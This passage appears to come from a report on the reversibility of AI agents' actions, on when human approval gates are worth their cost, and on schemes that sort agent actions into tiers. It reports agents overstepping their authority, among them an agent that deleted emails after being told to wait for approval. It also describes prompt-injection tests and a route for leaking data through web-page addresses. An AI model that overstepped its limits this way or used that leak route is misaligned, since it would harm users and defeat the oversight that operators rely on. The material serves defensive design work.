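The database experiment produced a similar loss. The agent created a table, and the researchers undid this by dropping the table, which deleted it and all its rows. If the table used automatic numbering, an empty internal table remained, so the database differed slightly from its original state. If someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the start and the end would have passed. When the researchers checked for new rows before undoing the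 action, they left the table in place and the row survived.

Another database tool changed existing rows and made each change permanent before returning, so the database's ROLLBACK command could not undo it. But the researchers had saved the old values and could write them back if the row still held what the agent had put there. This worked even when someone had edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, the undo left the newer value in place. The tool was labeled R4, but the saved values and this check let the researchers reverse this particular change.

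In the ordinary case, a "soft reset" in Git, the version-tracking program, undid an agent's commit (a saved version) and restored everything the researchers measured. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A developer who then committed again would get an ordinary version with no record that it joined two branches. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the top of the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

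Closing a browser tab gave the most varied results. The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. An unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a rich text editor, which allows formatting, it didn't come back in any browser. If the page had saved every change locally, the full draft came back in all three. The researchers ran Safari through its normal desktop interface and automated the other two without a visible window, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Either way, nobody could tell from the command "close tab" whether the draft would survive.

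These experiments show that undo commands can fail, but not how often they do. Waghmare and Sufi picked cases to test particular claims instead of sampling them, and used only a few short texts. The agent and the colleague made their edits one after the other, so the results don't cover simultaneous edits. The researchers also left out crashes, expired backups and changes to access, some of which would probably make recovery harder.

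### Five hard cases

Deleting a public post is the clearest case of an undo command that doesn't undo the action. The website may look as it did before, but readers remember the post and may have copied it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. But when a notice is incidental, as when moving a calendar meeting automatically alerts the guests, they classify the action by whether someone can restore the meeting time. They concede that the line between intended delivery and incidental notices needs clearer guidance.

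Whether a payment can be undone depends on who holds the money. A shop whose agent overcharges a customer can refund the difference on its own authority, which usually makes the charge compensable. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier has to persuade the supplier to return the money, so the payment is at best hard to recover unless a contract sets out how to reclaim it. If the recipient is a fraudster who has emptied the account, the payment is irreversible in practice. Even a refund may not cover all the harm, since the overcharge might have caused the customer's rent payment to fail. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund on paper doesn't prove that the consequences were bounded.

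Researchers disagree most about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Metere calls it irreversible in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026). In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), Safin and Balta rate it reversible in an example where a public body's agent emails incoming documents to the department responsible. Each could be right about the emails they have in mind. A department that gets the wrong document can pass it on, and a guest who gets the wrong meeting time can get a correction before setting out. But if an agent emails one patient's test results to another, no correction makes the recipient forget them. Whether the harm can be undone depends on whether it comes from the recipient believing something false, which a quick correction may fix, or from knowing something private.

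An administrator can replace a revoked password in a minute, but until then the employee can't work, and any program that used the old password stops until someone updates it. An agent could also revoke the access it would need to reverse its own mistake. Putting all such changes in R3 is therefore a sensible default, though it groups trivial cases with serious ones. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes actions that need a person to recover from them with actions included because of their category.

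Giving a patient a drug is irreversible even if the drug has an antidote. Naloxone can block the effects of an opioid overdose, but it may wear off before the opioid does, and it can't repair an injury the patient suffered while not breathing. Giving the opioid belongs in R3 at best, and in R4 if the injury is permanent. If an agent only orders the drug, the hospital can cancel the order until a nurse gives the dose, provided the cancellation reaches the nurse in time.

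### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can use, and used AI to help draft and audit the labels. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect, 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, judging that the other two had too little evidence to rate. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67, and were lower for six. By Sufi's standard, the draft labels were too optimistic much more often than too cautious.

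This is a weak test of the labels. Sufi had helped write the paper and supplied only the first nine ratings one by one. For the other 139, Sufi approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. At least one proposal wrongly treated a browser search tool as having no effect, missing an option that writes the results to a file. Seeing the AI's proposals would, if anything, make a reviewer more likely to agree with labels that an AI had helped draft, so a match rate of about half is not reassuring.

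The match rate differed widely between classes. The ratings matched 58 of 68 labels (85%) for tools in the two extreme classes, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 (21%) for tools in the three classes in between. The review deliberately included every tool in the rare R1 and R2 classes. If the match rates within each class held for all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match.

Agreement was lowest for tools labelled restorable. Sufi agreed with that label for one of the 31 tools, and rated 15 as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Both vary between companies, so a label in a public list can't settle them. Operators should test restoration on their own systems before letting an agent act without a check on the grounds that its action is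 restorable.

### Snapshots, drafts and delays

Because reversibility depends on the system around the agent, an operator can often move an action to a safer class. Metere gives an example with two identical file writes. One passes through a buffer that holds the change and can discard it, so the write is reversible. The other bypasses the buffer and is irreversible. The system can distinguish them by the route each write took, without analysing the file.

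Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes taking a snapshot, or copy of the data, before every deletion, overwrite or database change. Restoring a snapshot can erase later work, and the snapshot itself can fail, so Fokou overstates the case in claiming that nothing within the system's own control is then truly irreversible. Fokou does accept that sent emails, published messages and calls to outside services may be impossible to undo, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

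Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for counting an action as restorable because of a snapshot. The operator must state what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If it can't, the action goes back to its original class. In the file experiment, an edit without a copy went back to R4 and didn't go ahead. A snapshot of a file covers only that file, so it can't justify a lower class for a payment or for another program that the edit triggers.

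It makes sense to keep snapshots where the agent can't delete them, since PocketOS lost access to its backups along with the volume they were on. Some deletions should not have a snapshot. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, a hidden copy would mean the company still has it.

An agent can first draft an action that would otherwise take effect immediately, which Safin and Balta call write staging. The agent writes a pending record, and the official record doesn't change until a person or system promotes the draft. Discarding a bad draft takes almost no effort. The final step may still be irreversible, but the agent can do all the preparation without a check, and a second checker needs to review the draft only when it becomes official.

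A delay does the same for actions that have no draft form. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions is one example, and a company could also hold payments until the next morning. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. Suppose that people notice mistakes at a constant rate, after an average of T hours. The chance that someone notices within a window of w hours is then:

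1 − e^(−w/T)

With a 48-hour delay, people would catch 86% of mistakes in time if they took a day on average to notice them, but only 25% if they took a week. A delay would therefore protect a database of live bookings much better than an archive that nobody opens. It also postpones every correct action, which hardly matters for deleting old files but does for ordering an urgent antibiotic.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can, such as adding a way to cancel or leaving the irreversible steps until last. Their proof follows almost directly from how they define the classes, so it adds little evidence, but the practical advice is sound. A better model can still help by making fewer mistakes.

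Few agent systems seem ready for this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, was one of the rarest capabilities. Most of the systems also kept no record linking bad information to the actions the agent took because of it. An operator who discovers that an agent's address book was wrong, for example, may be unable to list the payments that went to the wrong recipients.

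### The lost television edit

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4 denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error responsible and no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in the outcome, but its investigation is better evidence than a claim from a newspaper's sources, so the case probably doesn't belong on a list of agent failures.

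The loss of editing work on a Swedish reality season shows that backups can fail, whether a person or an AI agent deletes the files. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, put the loss at hundreds of days of work. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved to 2027.

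Deleting the edit would have been restorable (R1) with a working backup. Without one, it was hard to recover (R3), because editors had to redo the work by hand. The deletion itself would have looked the same beforehand in either case. An agent's operator can check whether backups work by regularly restoring one to a separate system and comparing it with the original. Until a test restore has succeeded, the operator should classify deletions as if there were no backup.

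## When a second check is worth its cost

Some actions that nobody can undo still don't need a second check. An agent may send thousands of routine emails a week, and a person who read each one first would probably spend more time than the mistakes would cost. The argument for making an action wait has four premises:

1. An error in the action would do serious harm.
2. Nobody could repair the harm afterwards.
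3. A check would catch errors that the agent missed.
4. No cheaper or stronger safeguard would do the job.

### Testing the premises

The relevant harm is what an error would cause, which may have little to do with how important the action sounds. Sending $200,000 to the wrong account could lose the whole sum, while sending it to the right account a day late might cost almost nothing. So an operator has to ask which errors a particular tool call could contain.

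Repair is usually a matter of degree. Railway restored PocketOS's database, but by then the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings.

People often take the third premise for granted. In the 2026 nursing trial, a second nurse caught only about a third of the errors that a single nurse would have missed.

The fourth premise is false more often than operators might expect. At PocketOS, a token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the deletion without using any reviewer time.

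Even if all four premises are true, whether the action should wait also depends on how often the error occurs and how much time and effort the check takes. The agent might make the error once in a billion attempts, or the check might delay hundreds of correct actions for each mistake it catches.

### The cost rule

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a chance p of being wrong. If a wrong action goes ahead, it causes a loss L, and a share s of that loss can be recovered afterwards. Without a check, the expected loss is p·(1−s)·L.

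A check with detection rate d catches that share of the errors, so on average it saves p·d·(1−s)·L. It costs c each time, mostly in the checker's time. It also blocks or delays a share f of correct actions, and each of these false stops costs D. Since the action is correct with probability 1−p, false stops cost (1−p)·f·D on average. The check is worth having when:

p·d·(1−s)·L > c + (1−p)·f·D

The first three premises correspond to L, 1−s and d. The fourth isn't in the formula, because the formula only compares a check with doing nothing. To test the fourth premise, an operator also has to work out the costs and savings of the alternatives.

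Simpler versions of this rule are decades old. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard cost-loss model, in which a system sends an answer for review if the chance of a fault exceeds c/L. The rule above gives the same result if the checker catches every error and never stops a correct action, and none of the loss can be recovered.

Reviewers can also add errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that accounts for this when checking data that software has read from financial documents. In the notation used here, review is worthwhile only if p > r + c/L, where r is the chance that the entry is still wrong after review. If the software gets 0.2% of entries wrong and a tired clerk leaves 0.3% wrong, review does harm even if it is free. An approval gate avoids this problem if the checker can only allow or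 refuse an action, not edit it.

### Two worked cases

In these illustrative cases, an agent gets one action in 500 wrong (p = 0.002) and a check catches 60% of the errors (d = 0.6). If an error would lose $200,000 with no chance of recovery, the check is worth 0.002 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $240 each time. For a file edit where a mistake costs $500 and a saved copy recovers 99% of the loss, the check is worth 0.002 × 0.6 × 0.01 × $500 = $0.006.

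Suppose a developer earning $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each check and wrongly stops 5% of correct actions, and each false stop costs $100. The check then costs about $20: $15 for the developer's time and $5 for false stops. That is well worth paying for the $200,000 action but far too much for the file edit. Even when the check is worth its cost, most of the actions it stops are correct. In 10,000 actions, the developer would catch 12 errors and wrongly stop about 499 correct actions.

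A program could check the file edit for almost nothing, but if each false stop cost a dollar, the program would have to stop fewer than 0.6% of correct edits to be worth running. Anthropic's automatic checker for Claude Code stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls in the company's own test, according to gu-log (2026), so it would narrowly meet that limit.

Whether a check is worth its cost can depend heavily on d, its detection rate. The table shows the value of a check at different values of d, with p still at 0.002 and nothing recoverable. To break even, a $20 check needs to catch only 5% of errors when the loss is $200,000, but 50% when the loss is $20,000.

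| Detection rate | Worth of the check, $20,000 loss | Worth of the check, $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $20 |
| 13.6% | $5.44 | $54.40 |
| 19% | $7.60 | $76 |
| 60% | $24 | $240 |
| 89% | $35.60 | $356 |

All of these rates except the 60% come from tests of checks on coding agents. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people in an Anthropic test caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, and only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker caught 89% of the same commands. But BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test in which the checker caught only 19% of the actions it should have stopped. That test used cleanup and restart jobs with instructions that varied in how specific they were, and apparently an earlier version of the checker. An operator who relies on a detection rate from someone else's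 test could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

The detection rate also depends on how many checks the operator requires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. The cost rule leaves out this effect because it applies to one action at a time. If a stream of requests to approve file edits lowered the developer's detection rate from 60% to 50%, every check on a $200,000 action would be worth $40 less.

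### How often agents are wrong

The chance of an error is usually harder to estimate than the loss it would cause. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes deleting branches of shared code, uploading an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and attempting to change the structure of a production database. An operator can use a log like this to decide which errors to plan for, but it doesn't give the error rate.

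In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. They collected 44 real cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research, then expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, healthcare and software. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and one or more actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the agent could consult a forum about a programming error but not post there from the user's account.

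The test environment didn't block the unauthorised actions, but it always left the agent a permitted way to finish the task. The agent could also ask a simulated user questions. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 combinations. Another model judged the results, and a person who labelled 100 runs without seeing its judgements agreed with it on 97.

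Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

An operator shouldn't use the 19.2% violation rate as p in the cost rule. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had misbehaved before, so ordinary work should produce fewer violations. The rate is also per run, not per tool call. If a run had 20 calls, each equally likely to be a violation, a 19.2% rate would mean about 1% per call. And over a third of the violations came from tasks in which the unauthorised action did no direct harm.

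Other features of the study make its rate too low to use as p. It counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, and it didn't count authorised actions that the agent got wrong, such as a payment with two digits swapped.

The study's comparison of 91 matched pairs of tasks is probably more useful to operators than the overall rate. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Operators therefore can't safely assume that p is much lower for actions with a large L.

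Asking the agent how likely it is to be right doesn't solve the problem. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then decide whether to act on them or pass the decision to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed decisions to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

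These are small or older models, and newer ones may judge themselves better, but another result probably still applies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to compare the costs and gave it an accuracy figure for each case. It made the right choice almost every time with the figure, and about 84% of the time without it. An agent may therefore be able to apply the cost rule quite well if someone else supplies p.

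An operator can estimate p from its own approval gate. If a checker finds 12 real errors in 10,000 actions and catches 60% of planted errors in tests, the agent made about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors, so p is about 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

### Disasters, emergencies and small sums

The rule may not give a usable answer for rare disasters. If an agent has made 1,000 deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, or it could be one in a million. If a wrong deletion would cost $10 million and a check catches 60% of errors, the check would be worth $18,000 at the higher error rate and $6 at the lower one. The operator would need about three million deletions without a mistake to rule out an error rate above one in a million.

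Multiplying averages can also understate the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated 500,000 sessions of an agent that handles customer requests and can move money. In 3% of sessions, an attacker made harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the damage larger, all at once. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. The cost rule can understate the loss in the same way if p, s and L are averaged separately. One remedy is to apply the rule separately to normal operation and to an attack.

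A company can't judge from the average loss whether it would survive the actual loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million costs $10,000 on average, which a small firm could perhaps afford, but losing the $10 million would bankrupt it. For such actions, it makes more sense to decide how often the loss would be tolerable and ask whether a check can keep it that rare. In the simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, review alone still left about 660 irreversible transfers per million sessions.

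Some actions can't wait for a reviewer, because delay adds to c whether the action is correct or mistaken. If each minute of waiting costs $50 and a reviewer takes ten minutes to respond, the delay costs $500, which is more than the $240 the check is worth in the $200,000 case.

Hospitals face this problem with concentrated potassium chloride, a high-alert drug that a patient with dangerously low potassium may need urgently. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* (Ofek, Magnezi and colleagues, 2016) describes an Israeli hospital that replaced the concentrate with ready-diluted bags on most wards. The hospital kept an emergency route: a doctor prescribes the concentrate for a named patient, and a critical care department supplies it when the pharmacy is closed. An agent's emergency powers could be similarly narrow. If it detects a stolen password, it could suspend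 the account for an hour without asking, but wait for approval before deleting anything.

Small actions are a problem for the rule only if their errors are connected. If an agent makes 100,000 unrelated file edits, checking them all is worth 100,000 times as much as checking one but also takes 100,000 times as much work, so the number of edits doesn't change whether checking is worthwhile.

Errors are often connected, though. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 payments of $40 using one file of bank details. With the same p and d as before, checking a single payment is worth about five cents. But if the file is wrong, all $200,000 could go to the wrong accounts, so checking the file once could be worth $240. When payments share a source of error, operators should apply the rule to the whole batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a spending limit above which an agent must ask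 a person. If the limit covers the running total, an agent can't avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

Errors can also spread when an agent relies on its own unchecked work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with an expected harm per unchecked action that rises with the share of actions left unchecked. Checking only some actions can then be the cheapest policy, whereas without this effect it is cheapest to check either everything or nothing. In the book's example, the expected harm from an unchecked action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That fraction depends on how quickly errors spread, which few operators will know.

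### Removing the permission instead

Sometimes it is better to make an error impossible than to try to catch it. Vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, is nearly always fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine. *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017), a safety notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends diluting the drug in a small bag instead of using a syringe. The bag holds too much fluid for a spinal injection and is mechanically difficult to use that way. By 2021, 94% of hospitals in a survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices said they fully complied.

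British hospitals tried both removing concentrated potassium and requiring a second signature for it. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 clinical areas after a national order to restrict the drug. They found it in only five of the 125 areas that weren't supposed to have it. Of the 87 areas that did have it, 13 had records missing a second signature, and staff in one intensive care unit refused to sign the register because of the time it took. The hospitals had about six weeks' warning of the inspection, so everyday compliance may have been worse for both measures.

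Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, argue that some harms can only be managed by preventing them. Under their approach, a company limits its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose the limit is $2,500, and an irreversible event costing at least $50,000 happens in about 0.59% of sessions. These events could all fall within the worst 1%, where the average loss would then be at least $50,000 × 0.59, or nearly $30,000. The company can't meet its limit by improving recovery, because these losses can't be recovered. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that it needs "a permission the agent cannot hold", or a separate route with its own authorisation for the action.

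That conclusion depends mainly on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring that raises an alarm as money leaves the account, but false for an approval gate that holds the payment until it is approved. They accept that if review can block some of these actions, the minimum loss falls in proportion and a check can partly replace prevention.

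In Nagaraj and Lee's example, simulated irreversible losses averaged about $148,000 across the worst 1% of sessions, so a check would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the $2,500 limit. With a $30,000 limit, it would have to stop only about 80%. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these figures for illustration, including the $2,500 limit. They also assume that each irreversible event costs at least a fixed amount and that a short list of scenarios covers the possible attacks. Their result is a good reason to consider removal before a check, but it doesn't prove that every irreversible action needs removal.

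In the cost rule, removing a permission counts as a check that blocks every use of it, right or wrong, so d and f are both 1. If the agent never needs the permission, removing it blocks no correct uses and has almost no downside. For example, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It started deleting them anyway, and Yue couldn't stop it from a phone. An agent with read-only access to the inbox could still have made the suggestions.

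If the agent sometimes needs the permission, the operator has to compare the costs. In the $200,000 case, a check that catches 60% of errors costs $20 and still leaves an expected loss of $160 per action. If a person could do the action for $50 and was no more likely to get it wrong than the agent with its check, removing the permission would save $20.

Operators can't rely on agents to leave unnecessary permissions unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more authority than they needed over 30% of the time.

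It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict them from task descriptions, using 600 tasks at a fictional company. Limiting each department's agents to that department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks then lacked a permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set for practical use. The 84.4% also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions the model removed by mistake.

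*PRISM* (2026) tested a different way of reducing permissions and had similar results. The method cut the damage an agent could cause to 15.9% of what was possible with full permissions, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

An agent that lacks a permission could ask for it, and a second checker could review that request instead of every later use. This resembles the potassium policy, under which 16 of the 20 British hospital trusts still allowed the concentrate on other wards for named patients. But at Noyan's error rate, about one task in five would need a request, which may be too many for a person to review carefully.

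## Sorting agent actions into tiers

An agent can make thousands of tool calls a day, too many for anyone to work out the value of checking each one. Operators therefore sort actions into tiers, with the same rule in each tier for what must happen before the agent acts. A hospital with a list of high-alert drugs has two tiers, one for drugs on the list and one for all others. Researchers have proposed finer schemes for agents, but these disagree even about ordinary actions such as uploading a file.

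### How different schemes assign an action

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. It has one of the simplest schemes for sorting actions, in which the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs at once, while uploading a file always is, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model looks at the proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

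These labels don't account for harm. The user has to approve the upload of a holiday photo just as they would the upload of a payroll file. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by both reversibility and the damage a mistake would do. Its approval gate first blocks every action on a list of dangerous ones, then allows every action on a list of low-risk ones. It sends the rest to a person, including any action that nobody anticipated when writing the lists.

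A more elaborate scheme, written for software security work, comes from Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. It has five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- **Time-criticality:** how long the decision can wait, compared with how long a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the agent, ideally an ordinary program or a mathematical proof, can test the result.
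- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information the agent acts on, or whether the action changes the AI system itself.

Together these set the most autonomy an agent may have for a given action.

| Highest autonomy allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the agent acts, and people hear about it afterwards if at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm is low, an independent test exists and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate security alerts |
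| Bounded: the agent acts within limits that a person set beforehand | The action is easy to undo or verify and can't wait for review, or it misses only one condition for full autonomy | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
| Approved: a person approves each action | Harm is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review | Merging generated code that handles logins |
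| Advisory: the agent advises and a person acts | No good independent test exists, and either harm is high or attackers have influence | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
| None: a person always decides | The action changes the rules or the models | Disabling a safeguard or widening the agent's limits |

By these rules, the PocketOS deletion needed a person's approval. The potential harm was high, the company couldn't undo it, and a routine staging job left plenty of time for a review.

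The other schemes don't consider time-criticality, which matters in an attack. An intruder copying files may finish before a person approves a block. Ghanem would have a person decide in advance which blocks the agent may impose and for how long, then audit a sample of the blocks it imposes.

The rules in the table can conflict. For example, an action might be easy to undo, easy to verify and out of attackers' reach, but do great harm if it were a mistake. It misses only one condition for full autonomy, so one rule lets the agent act within limits, while another requires approval if there is time because the potential harm is high. Ghanem doesn't say which rule takes priority, though one example suggests that reversibility matters more. In that example, an agent may cut a live machine off from the network without approval only if the operator has tested automatic restoration. Ghanem also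 leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low, and reports no experiment on whether different people would assign the same levels.

Hand-assigned labels also need someone to keep them up to date. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, avoid much of this work by computing tiers from the tools themselves. L3M is a system from Amazon for running agents, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The code of each tool states which kinds of effect it can have, such as reading files, changing files or sending code to a remote server. L3M classifies the tool by whichever of these effects is hardest to undo:

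- **Jail:** the tool only reads.
- **Tame:** L3M can restore whatever the tool changes.
- **Feral:** L3M can restore the agent's own state, but outsiders may already have seen the change.
- **Wild:** nobody can undo the effect.

A tool's author can declare a stricter tier than the code implies but not a milder one. If a tool's declaration overstates how much of its work L3M can undo, the system will not start.

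L3M lowers a tool's tier to tame if a permit limits in advance what every effect of the tool can reach, even if nobody can undo those effects. For example, an agent can send code without review to the repositories named in its permit. A command shell can run almost any program and has no comparable limit, so L3M reviews every shell call by default.

The schemes therefore differ on whether an agent needs approval to send a file to a public code repository. Magentic-UI would ask the user, because it treats every upload as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, so their policy would require explicit authorisation. Ghanem's rules would usually require approval, unless the harm was low and a program could verify the file. L3M would let the agent send the file without review, because a person approved the repository when granting the permit.

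L3M's rule makes sense for a private repository, where an agent may save its work dozens of times a day. It is much less convincing for a public one, because approving a destination does not mean approving everything the agent might send there. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file it is allowed to send. An operator could keep the rule for private repositories and require a check for public ones.

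Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much an agent can do with tools that need no review. They gave agents 37 computing tasks and three attempts at each. L3M's agents solved 27.0% of the tasks with only these tools and 41.7% when they also had an unreviewed shell. Tools that need no review were therefore enough to solve about two-thirds as many tasks as the agents solved with the shell. This is only a rough guide, because there were few tasks and L3M was untuned. Claude Code, with the same model and no permission checks, solved 59.5%.

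### Labels supplied by the toolmaker

Waghmare and Sufi attach a default policy to each of their five classes of action. An agent may take actions with no effect freely, and restorable actions if it reports them afterwards. Compensable actions need either approval or a budget approved in advance. Hard-to-recover actions need approval every time, and an agent may never take an irreversible action on its own authority. The software they tested is simpler and requests approval for any action that is compensable or worse.

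Someone still has to classify every tool. Many tools already have labels from their makers under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. These labels can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi turned the labels into classes. They classed read-only tools as having no effect, other open-world tools as irreversible, the remaining destructive tools as hard to recover, and the rest as restorable. No combination of labels produced the compensable class, because MCP has no label for it.

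They then compared the results with their own draft registry for the 481 tools that had usable labels. The two agreed on 363 tools and differed on 118, or about a quarter. The makers' labels led to a stricter class than the registry's for 85 of the 118 and a milder one for the other 33.

Only 61 of these differences would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. For 41 tools, the makers' labels would require approval and the registry's wouldn't. For the other 20, only the registry's would. The registry rates 14 of those 20 tools as irreversible, and the makers had marked ten of those 14 as read-only.

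The makers weren't necessarily wrong about the 20 tools, since the registry was itself a draft and Sufi's later ratings matched only about half of the labels reviewed. Still, the MCP specification warns operators not to trust a tool's labels unless they trust the source. The comparison may be most useful for finding tools that need a closer look. An operator could examine the few dozen tools for which two sets of labels differ on approval, and apply the stricter label in the meantime.

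### What a rule stops and how often it asks

To find out how tier rules would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied several of them to 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test collections. In 1,209 of the runs, the agent did a task for a user. In the other 949, the test's designers had planted malicious instructions in something the agent would read, such as a message or a web page. Without rerunning the agents, Waghmare and Sufi checked whether each rule would have held each recorded call for approval.

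The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the success could be linked to a particular action. The table shows how many of those 29 actions each rule would have held for verification, and how often the rule would have interrupted harmless work.

| Rule for asking | Linked attack actions held (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request (of 770) |
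|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard with file snapshots | 29 | 1,903 | 120 |
| Web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the operator has approved every destination. This includes opening a web page, because the request sends the page's address to the site's server, and the address can contain stolen data. An attacker who controls the site can then read a password from the site's log of requested addresses.

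The guard's whole advantage came from this treatment of web reading. It held 11 more attack actions than the rule for changes, and when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, all 11 got through. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent can leak data by reading the web, but it doesn't show that the guard is better at stopping other attacks.

The guard made only nine more requests than the rule for changes across 1,209 harmless runs, but both the extra protection and the extra requests were concentrated in tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service. There, the guard held all 14 linked attack actions, while the rule for changes held three. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, the guard made 47 requests, compared with 34 under the rule for changes, an increase of 38%. It made four fewer requests in office tasks and the same number elsewhere. A company whose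 agents mostly read messages and open links would notice the extra requests much more than the overall total suggests.

Every rule that usefully reduced requests also let more attacks through. Asking only about high-severity actions produced 43% fewer requests than asking about every change, but it held only half as many attack actions. Taking snapshots of files removed only one request from the harmless runs, because agents rarely made edits that qualified.

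All the rules that held at least 18 attack actions interrupted most harmless work. A person would have been prompted about more than one in five calls, and only 15% of the successful harmless runs would have finished without a prompt. At that rate, a person would reach 50 prompts after about 32 runs. In the Anthropic test described earlier, people who had answered 50 prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

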